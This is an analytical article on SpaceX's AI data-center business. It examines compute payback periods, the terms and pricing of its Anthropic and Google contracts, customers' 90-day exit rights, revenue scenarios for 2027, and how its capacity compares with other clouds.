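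### Does the compute pay for itself within a year?

Johnsen told investors in August that SpaceX was getting "less than a one-year payback" on its AI spending. If that holds, data centers that open early in 2027 could help pay for those that open later. But as Bavto pointed out, Johnsen didn't say which costs he counted. They could include power plants, cooling, land and interest, or only the GPUs.

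SemiAnalysis makes the same claim. It expects SpaceX to charge $30 billion to $50 billion a year per GW, which it says would repay the capital expenditure in less than a year. Its own numbers don't support that. At a cost of $50 billion per GW, payback takes exactly a year at the highest rent and 20 months at the lowest:

| Annual revenue per GW | Cost of $22.5 billion | Cost of $34.5 billion | Cost of $50 billion |
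|---|---|---|---|
| $15 billion (current, by Cape Fear Advisors' estimate) | 18 months | 28 months | 40 months |
| $30 billion | 9 months | 14 months | 20 months |
| $50 billion | 5 months | 8 months | 12 months |

Johnsen's claimed payback time is plausible for the GB300 sites, which cost less per gigawatt, if customers pay the high prices. It is much harder to achieve with Vera Rubin at $8 million a rack. All these payback times are too short, because they count all revenue as profit and assume that customers rent all the capacity from the first day.

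SemiAnalysis assumes that SpaceX will earn revenue from only half of the compute it adds in 2027 and use the rest to train Grok and Cursor models. Rent would then take twice as long to repay the whole expansion, between 24 and 40 months at $50 billion per GW.

The timing within 2027 matters just as much. If SpaceX added 10 GW evenly through the year, it would have an average of 5 GW of new capacity online. Renting out half of it would bring in:

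2.5 GW × $30–50 billion = $75–125 billion

That would close or nearly close the gap on Cape Fear Advisors' low estimate. On SemiAnalysis's estimate, SpaceX would still need $205 billion to $280 billion, equivalent to five or six more Apollo leases. SpaceX also has to pay for construction and chips months before a customer moves in and starts paying rent. If it opened most of the capacity in the second half of the year, as its current pace suggests, it would collect much less rent in 2027.

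Customers could help by paying in advance, but those who can leave on 90 days' notice have little reason to. The Primer Desk called the AI business "a leveraged wager on demand terminable at ninety days." SpaceX will owe Apollo's lessor rent for five years, whether or not its customers stay.

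## Who would rent the capacity, and would SpaceX be the biggest AI cloud?

From December 2026, SpaceX's known customers are due to pay it roughly $50 billion to $60 billion a year for computing, at several times the usual market price. Most of them can leave during 2027, and no customer has publicly signed up for the 10 GW that SpaceX plans to add that year. Even at 13 GW, SpaceX would probably have less data center capacity than Google, but it has a better chance of becoming the biggest neocloud.

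### Who rents from SpaceX now?

Anthropic is the largest customer. In May it agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, or nearly $45 billion in all, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). That price covered about 325,000 GPUs at Colossus and Colossus II.

The two companies have since enlarged the deal. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic and SpaceX*, compared both companies' filings and found that Anthropic now expects to spend up to $120.5 billion by some point in 2029. The monthly fee rises to about $3.1 billion once SpaceX delivers all the capacity, which Anthropic expects to happen in December.

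One customer supplied 34.5% of SpaceX's third-quarter revenue, or about $5 billion. SpaceX calls it "Customer B," and Bloomberg identified it as Anthropic, according to *Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue* (Stanciuc, 2026). Anthropic has overtaken the US government, long SpaceX's main source of income.

*SpaceX’s 10 GW Nvidia Vera Rubin Bet* (Park, 2026) reports that Google pays $920 million a month for roughly 110,000 GPUs. *SpaceX inks $38.7 billion computing power deal with Google* (The Straits Times, 2026) gives the term as October 2025 to June 2029, but the deal dates from June 2026. The article's total of about US$30 billion fits 33 monthly payments starting in October 2026. The $38.7 billion in the headline is in Singapore dollars.

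SpaceX has announced two more contracts without naming the customers:

| Customer | Monthly fee | Term | Earliest exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | About $3.1 billion from December | Into 2029 | April and May 2027 |
| Google | $920 million | October 2026 to June 2029 | During 2027 |
| Unnamed, signed in July | About $1.1 billion on average | Six months from October 2026 | Not disclosed |
| Unnamed, signed in September | $1.11 billion | From December 1, 2026 | Not disclosed |

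Chief financial officer Bret Johnsen announced the last of these at a Goldman Sachs conference. It is worth $13.3 billion a year, according to The News International's *SpaceX landed its fourth billion-dollar AI customer* (2026).

Adding up all four rows could count some money twice, because Anthropic signed or amended several agreements between May and October. The July contract may well be one of them, since its six months end in March 2027, when one of Anthropic's agreements first becomes cancelable. But the two unnamed contracts can't both be additions to Anthropic's original $1.25 billion a month, because the three together would come to almost $3.5 billion, more than the $3.1 billion in Anthropic's filing.

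Together, Anthropic and Google will pay about $48 billion a year. If the September contract belongs to a third company, the total is about $62 billion.

In the newest report, published on November 28, Musk says Google wants more computing from SpaceX (Kowalski, 2026, *Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Compute*). In October, the newsletter Beyond The Hype had predicted that Google would instead leave within months. Neither company appears to have announced a larger contract.

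### How easily can customers leave?

Anthropic and Google can cancel on 90 days' notice, and so can SpaceX. Musk said in May that the short notice period was SpaceX's idea. It lets SpaceX raise its prices or take processors back for Grok.

Anthropic's first possible exit date has moved later twice. Under the terms in SpaceX's May prospectus, which Willison (2026) quotes, the companies could give notice immediately. Under the final version in June, they had to wait three months before giving notice. Under the October terms, they can't give notice until January 2027 on one agreement and March 2027 on the other. Anthropic could leave the first by early April and the second by the end of May, before SpaceX has added most of its 2027 capacity.

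Google had a separate right to end the agreement if SpaceX failed to deliver the chips by September 30, with a month's grace. Kowalski says Google was already paying in late November, so SpaceX apparently delivered them.

The cancellation terms make the headline totals much less certain. The original Anthropic and Google deals were worth about $75 billion over their full terms, but SiliconANGLE's *SpaceX stock falls 8% as first earnings beat is overshadowed* (2026) put contracted sales from the cloud agreements signed that quarter at $14.1 billion, less than a fifth as much.

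SpaceX told the Securities and Exchange Commission in June that it could "easily" rent Anthropic's capacity to others if Anthropic left, because computing was so scarce. That was believable for the 325,000 GPUs Anthropic was renting then. In 2027, SpaceX might have to find tenants for much more returned capacity while also trying to fill several gigawatts of new buildings.

### What does Google pay for a gigawatt?

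Google's contract is the clearest guide to SpaceX's prices, because both the fee and the number of processors are public:

Annual fee: $920 million × 12 = $11.04 billion

Price per GPU-hour: $11.04 billion ÷ (110,000 × 8,760 hours) = about $11.50

Power: 110,000 × 2.2 kW = 0.242 GW

Price per GW: $11.04 billion ÷ 0.242 GW = about $46 billion a year

At SpaceX's figure of 2 kW per GB300, the price would be about $50 billion per GW a year. Either way, Google pays nearly four times SemiAnalysis's conservative market rate of $3 per GPU-hour, or $12 billion per GW a year.

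Anthropic's original contract was cheaper, at about $5.30 per GPU-hour, partly because many of the processors at the first Colossus are older. The 325,000 GPUs probably draw around 0.5 GW, which makes the price about $30 billion per GW. Nobody has published the number of processors in the enlarged deal, so its price per GW is unknown.

SemiAnalysis's range of $30 billion to $50 billion is therefore realistic for SpaceX's deals so far. Musk gave the same range in August for Vera Rubin, at $30 to $50 per watt, but told analysts to "take a guess as a guess," according to SpaceX's transcript. The two contracts behind the range date from May and June 2026, when SpaceX had only 1.0 to 1.4 GW in total, so they are weak evidence of what customers would pay for 10 GW more.

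### What are the buyers paying for?

Customers pay SpaceX's prices to get a large cluster quickly without a long commitment. SemiAnalysis expects SpaceX to keep delivering capacity within three to five months of an order. 卜 relayed SemiAnalysis's view that a 500 MW cluster available in three months, with a 90-day exit, is among the scarcest assets on the market.

Eliahou Ontiveros, Kan and Brookhart (2026) wrote in *Meta Compute* in July that Google's contract was "effectively a 3-month deal with automatic renewal," and that they had never seen a deal so large and so short. Google pays more than they usually see for short-term rentals, which involve smaller clusters.

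SemiAnalysis also explained why others haven't offered the same thing. Most neoclouds borrow to build, and their lenders want a customer signed up for several years. Amazon, Microsoft and Google could afford to do without that commitment, but they would rather use their capacity to sell their own AI services or strengthen ties with AI companies. SemiAnalysis thought that left Meta and Oracle as SpaceX's most likely competitors, and it expected Meta to sign a similar deal soon, probably with Anthropic. At $50 billion per GW a year, renting out 200 MW would earn Meta $10 billion a year.

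### Can AI companies afford these prices?

SemiAnalysis argues that they can, because 1 GW of GB300s can bring in over $100 billion a year from customers who pay to use an AI model. That is about $25 per GPU-hour, just over twice what Google pays SpaceX.

The $100 billion comes from a simulation. SemiAnalysis took records of real coding work and simulated how quickly a leading AI model would process them on GB300s. It then applied prices for the different kinds of text the model reads and writes. SemiAnalysis had to assume the model's design, because AI companies don't publish it. It says it has checked the simulator against many kinds of chips, but outsiders can't repeat the calculation.

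A simulation of paid work also leaves out much of what AI companies do with their processors, such as training new models, running experiments, serving free users and keeping spare machines for busy hours. Anthropic's accounts include all of this, and the returns are much lower. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company took in $11.6 billion and spent $5.6 billion on computing in the second quarter of 2026, or about $2 of revenue for every dollar spent on computing. SemiAnalysis's figures of $100 billion in revenue and $12 billion in rent work out to more than $8 for every dollar of rent.

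The ratio then got worse. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports third-quarter revenue of $17.0 billion and computing costs of $9.9 billion, or $1.72 of revenue for every dollar spent on computing. Anthropic spent $4.3 billion more on computing than in the previous quarter and took in $5.4 billion more, so each extra dollar spent brought in only about $1.26. Some of the new computing may not have been fully used yet, and some of it went into models that will earn money later.

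In the same filing, Anthropic says it bought $5.0 billion of short-term computing in the third quarter, which cost "significantly more" than similar computing under its multi-year contracts. It says this was a main cause of its $567 million operating loss. Anthropic doesn't name the supplier, but the amount nearly matches what SpaceX received from Customer B.

Anthropic is therefore willing to pay a high price for speed, but it plans to replace short-term computing with cheaper long-term capacity as that becomes available. Part of this plan, called Anthropic Direct, is to lease chips in dedicated data centers that partners run for it. Forlini reports $125.2 billion of rent over five-year leases. Anthropic has also committed $111 billion to Google Cloud, $110 billion to Amazon and $31 billion to Microsoft, according to a draft filing described by Parekh (2026) in *AI*. It could pay SpaceX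 up to $120.5 billion, more than it has committed to any of those three, but the SpaceX deal is the easiest for it to cancel.

Cape Fear Advisors expects SpaceX to be the first supplier Anthropic drops. The main reason to doubt this is that Anthropic may have to keep renting from SpaceX at the higher price if its other suppliers' projects run late. About $213.8 billion of Anthropic's other commitments are cancelable or depend on conditions such as the supplier raising money or finding a building, and Anthropic expects to pay nearly all of that after September 2027.

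### Would Microsoft rent 3 GW?

SemiAnalysis said in an August headline that Microsoft would be SpaceX's largest customer. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues imagined Microsoft renting 3 GW at $50 billion per GW a year, which they admitted "sounds insane" but considered realistic. As of early December, neither Microsoft nor SpaceX appears to have announced such a contract.

卜 described the forecast as a contract worth about $150 billion in total, but in the original, $150 billion is the cost of one year.

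The forecast starts from Microsoft's shortage of processors for its own products, which followed its October 2025 agreement to supply OpenAI with $250 billion of computing. SemiAnalysis estimates that commitment at about 7 GW. Microsoft can sell access to OpenAI's models without paying to train them, and it stopped sharing 20% of that revenue with OpenAI in April 2026. SemiAnalysis estimates that OpenAI pays Microsoft only about $14 billion per GW a year, so Microsoft could earn far more from the same machines by selling the models directly. If it rented capacity with a 90-day exit, it would also avoid a long-term liability.

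But Microsoft would need a great many new customers. To match the revenue per gigawatt that SemiAnalysis simulated, it would have to earn $300 billion a year from 3 GW, more than four times Anthropic's current annualized revenue of about $68 billion. If Microsoft earned only half that much per gigawatt, all of it would go to SpaceX as rent.

Microsoft also has cheaper capacity on the way. In the first seven months of 2026, it signed contracts for more than 10 GW, worth about $300 billion over their full terms. Renting 3 GW from SpaceX for one year would cost half as much. SemiAnalysis notes that most of the 10 GW arrives in late 2027 and 2028, leaving a gap until then. But SpaceX's new capacity will probably also arrive mostly in the second half of 2027, so Microsoft might need SpaceX's capacity for only a few months before its own sites open.

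A smaller deal is easier to believe. Renting 0.3 GW at $50 billion per GW would cost $15 billion a year, not much more than Google already pays.

### Could SpaceX reach a $300 billion run rate?

SemiAnalysis predicts that SpaceX will reach $300 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2027, even if it rents out only half of the computing it adds that year. The free part of the August article doesn't show the full calculation, but this one leads to the same result:

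$100 billion expected by the end of 2026 + (5 GW × $40 billion) = $300 billion

SpaceX is on course for the first part. Its rockets, satellites and other businesses outside AI took in about $7 billion in the third quarter, based on the total revenue reported by 金融界. The AI segment took in another $2.5 billion from customers other than Customer B. Together, that is an annual rate of about $38 billion. Adding $48 billion from Anthropic and Google gives $86 billion. If the September contract is separate, it would bring the total to nearly $100 billion.

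The rest depends on how much SpaceX builds and what it can charge:

| New capacity in 2027 | Half rented out | Price per GW a year | Total annualized revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 GW | 5 GW | $50 billion | $350 billion |
| 10 GW | 5 GW | $40 billion | $300 billion |
| 10 GW | 5 GW | $12 billion | $160 billion |
| 4 GW | 2 GW | $40 billion | $180 billion |
| 4 GW | 2 GW | $12 billion | $124 billion |

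The 4 GW rows use analyst Jeff Pu's estimate of SpaceX's Vera Rubin supply. All five rows assume that SpaceX keeps its existing customers at today's prices, so the $12 billion cases are still optimistic. If the market price fell that far, Anthropic and Google could cancel and demand the lower price.

SemiAnalysis's total also depends on customers with a great deal of money. At $40 billion per gigawatt, renting 5 GW would cost them $200 billion a year. Anthropic, one of the world's largest buyers of computing, expects to pay $69.8 billion under all its commitments in the year to September 2027.

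Musk told analysts in August that SpaceX's internal forecast for reaching $1 trillion in annual revenue had moved up a year, to 2030. The Next Web's *Elon Musk said SpaceX will hit $1trn in revenue by 2030* noted that this would mean growing about tenfold in four years. The forecast covers the whole company, including Starlink and rockets. At $50 billion per GW, renting out 10 GW of computing would bring in $500 billion a year, and 20 GW would bring in $1 trillion. Renting out all 13 GW, with nothing left for Grok, would bring in $390 billion to $650 billion a year at Musk's range of prices.

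### Will prices fall as supply grows?

Musk expects prices to rise, because demand for AI computing is growing much faster than memory output.

The supply of AI computing is growing much faster than the supply of memory, though. Pu expects Nvidia's customers to receive 18 to 19 GW of Vera Rubin racks in 2027, more than the computing power of all the AI data centers Epoch AI tracks. Each new generation of processors also does more work per watt. Some of these racks will replace older machines or go to companies that don't rent out computing, but that much new capacity should make large clusters easier to find.

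SpaceX would account for much of this growth. It can charge Google about $11.50 an hour because clusters that large are hard to get at short notice, but its own expansion would make them less scarce. Microsoft's new sites and any capacity Meta rents out would add to the supply at about the same time.

Demand could still grow fast enough to keep prices high. Anthropic's revenue rose 47% in the third quarter, though the $5.4 billion increase was smaller than the second quarter's $6.8 billion.

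With a 90-day notice period, SpaceX would feel a fall in prices within months, but its payments on the Apollo lease wouldn't adjust.

### Would SpaceX be the world's biggest AI cloud?

SpaceX probably wouldn't have the most data center capacity. Knuhtsen and colleagues compare 13 GW with everything Google will have built from 1999 to 2026, but they give no figure for Google in the free part of their article. If the comparison is right, Google will already have about 13 GW at the end of 2026, and SpaceX could match it by the end of 2027 only if Google built nothing that year.

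In August, SemiAnalysis forecast that Amazon's cloud business and Google would each spend $300 billion to $500 billion in 2027, about as much as SpaceX. At the same $50 billion per GW, that would add 6 to 10 GW to Google's total, bringing it to 19 to 23 GW. This estimate is rough because Google uses many of its own chips and some of the money will go to other things.

The available figures for the other companies measure different things, so they don't give a proper ranking:

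| Company | Capacity | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| SpaceX | 13 GW at the end of 2027 | Target for AI processors; about 6.3–7 GW on Pu's chip estimate |
| Google | 19–23 GW at the end of 2027 | All data centers, projected from SemiAnalysis's estimates |
| Amazon | 6–10 GW added in 2027 | The same spending calculation; excludes what it already has |
| Microsoft | Over 10 GW contracted in 2026 | Mostly due in late 2027 and 2028; excludes what it already has |
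| Meta | Nearly 10 GW of deals since early 2024 | Capacity from other companies; excludes most of its own buildings |

Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave and others each provide part of OpenAI's computing, and OpenAI uses it instead of renting it out. These suppliers therefore don't belong in the table as a single competitor.

The figures for Google and Amazon also include data centers for search, video, storage and ordinary cloud computing. SpaceX's 13 GW would go almost entirely to AI processors, so SpaceX would rank higher if only AI computing were counted. Pu expects SpaceX to receive more Vera Rubin racks than any other Nvidia customer in 2027, but his figures leave out Google's and Amazon's own chips.

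But an AI cloud rents its computing to others, so the fairest comparison excludes the computing each company uses itself. Meta's total then drops almost to zero, and Google's no longer includes the computing behind its search engine and its own models. SpaceX's total also shrinks. At $30 billion to $50 billion per GW, its current contracts cover about 1 to 2 GW. If it added 10 GW in 2027 and rented out half, as SemiAnalysis assumes, it would have 6 to 7 GW of rented capacity. If it had only enough chips to add 4 GW and still rented out half, it would have 3 to 4 GW.

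Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI covers about 7 GW, though some may open after 2027. Microsoft also has other AI customers, and Anthropic alone has committed more than $100 billion each to Amazon and Google. SpaceX might be the biggest AI cloud if it met its full target and Microsoft's sites ran late, but SemiAnalysis doesn't show that in the free part of its article.

SpaceX could rank higher by revenue. At about $14 billion per GW, OpenAI's full 7 GW would bring Microsoft about $98 billion a year. SpaceX could earn more than that from 2.5 GW at $40 billion per GW, as long as customers kept paying its prices.

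SpaceX would likely be the largest neocloud even if it misses the target by a wide margin. CoreWeave, one of its largest competitors, expected to have 1.7 GW of active power at the end of 2026. SpaceX already had that much compute in September, though it didn't rent out all of it. Smaller competitors may struggle to borrow. Stanciuc reported that Musk wrote in October that debt markets had "almost entirely shut off" money for companies that depend on AI data centers. SpaceX can also borrow against its income from Starlink and rocket launches.
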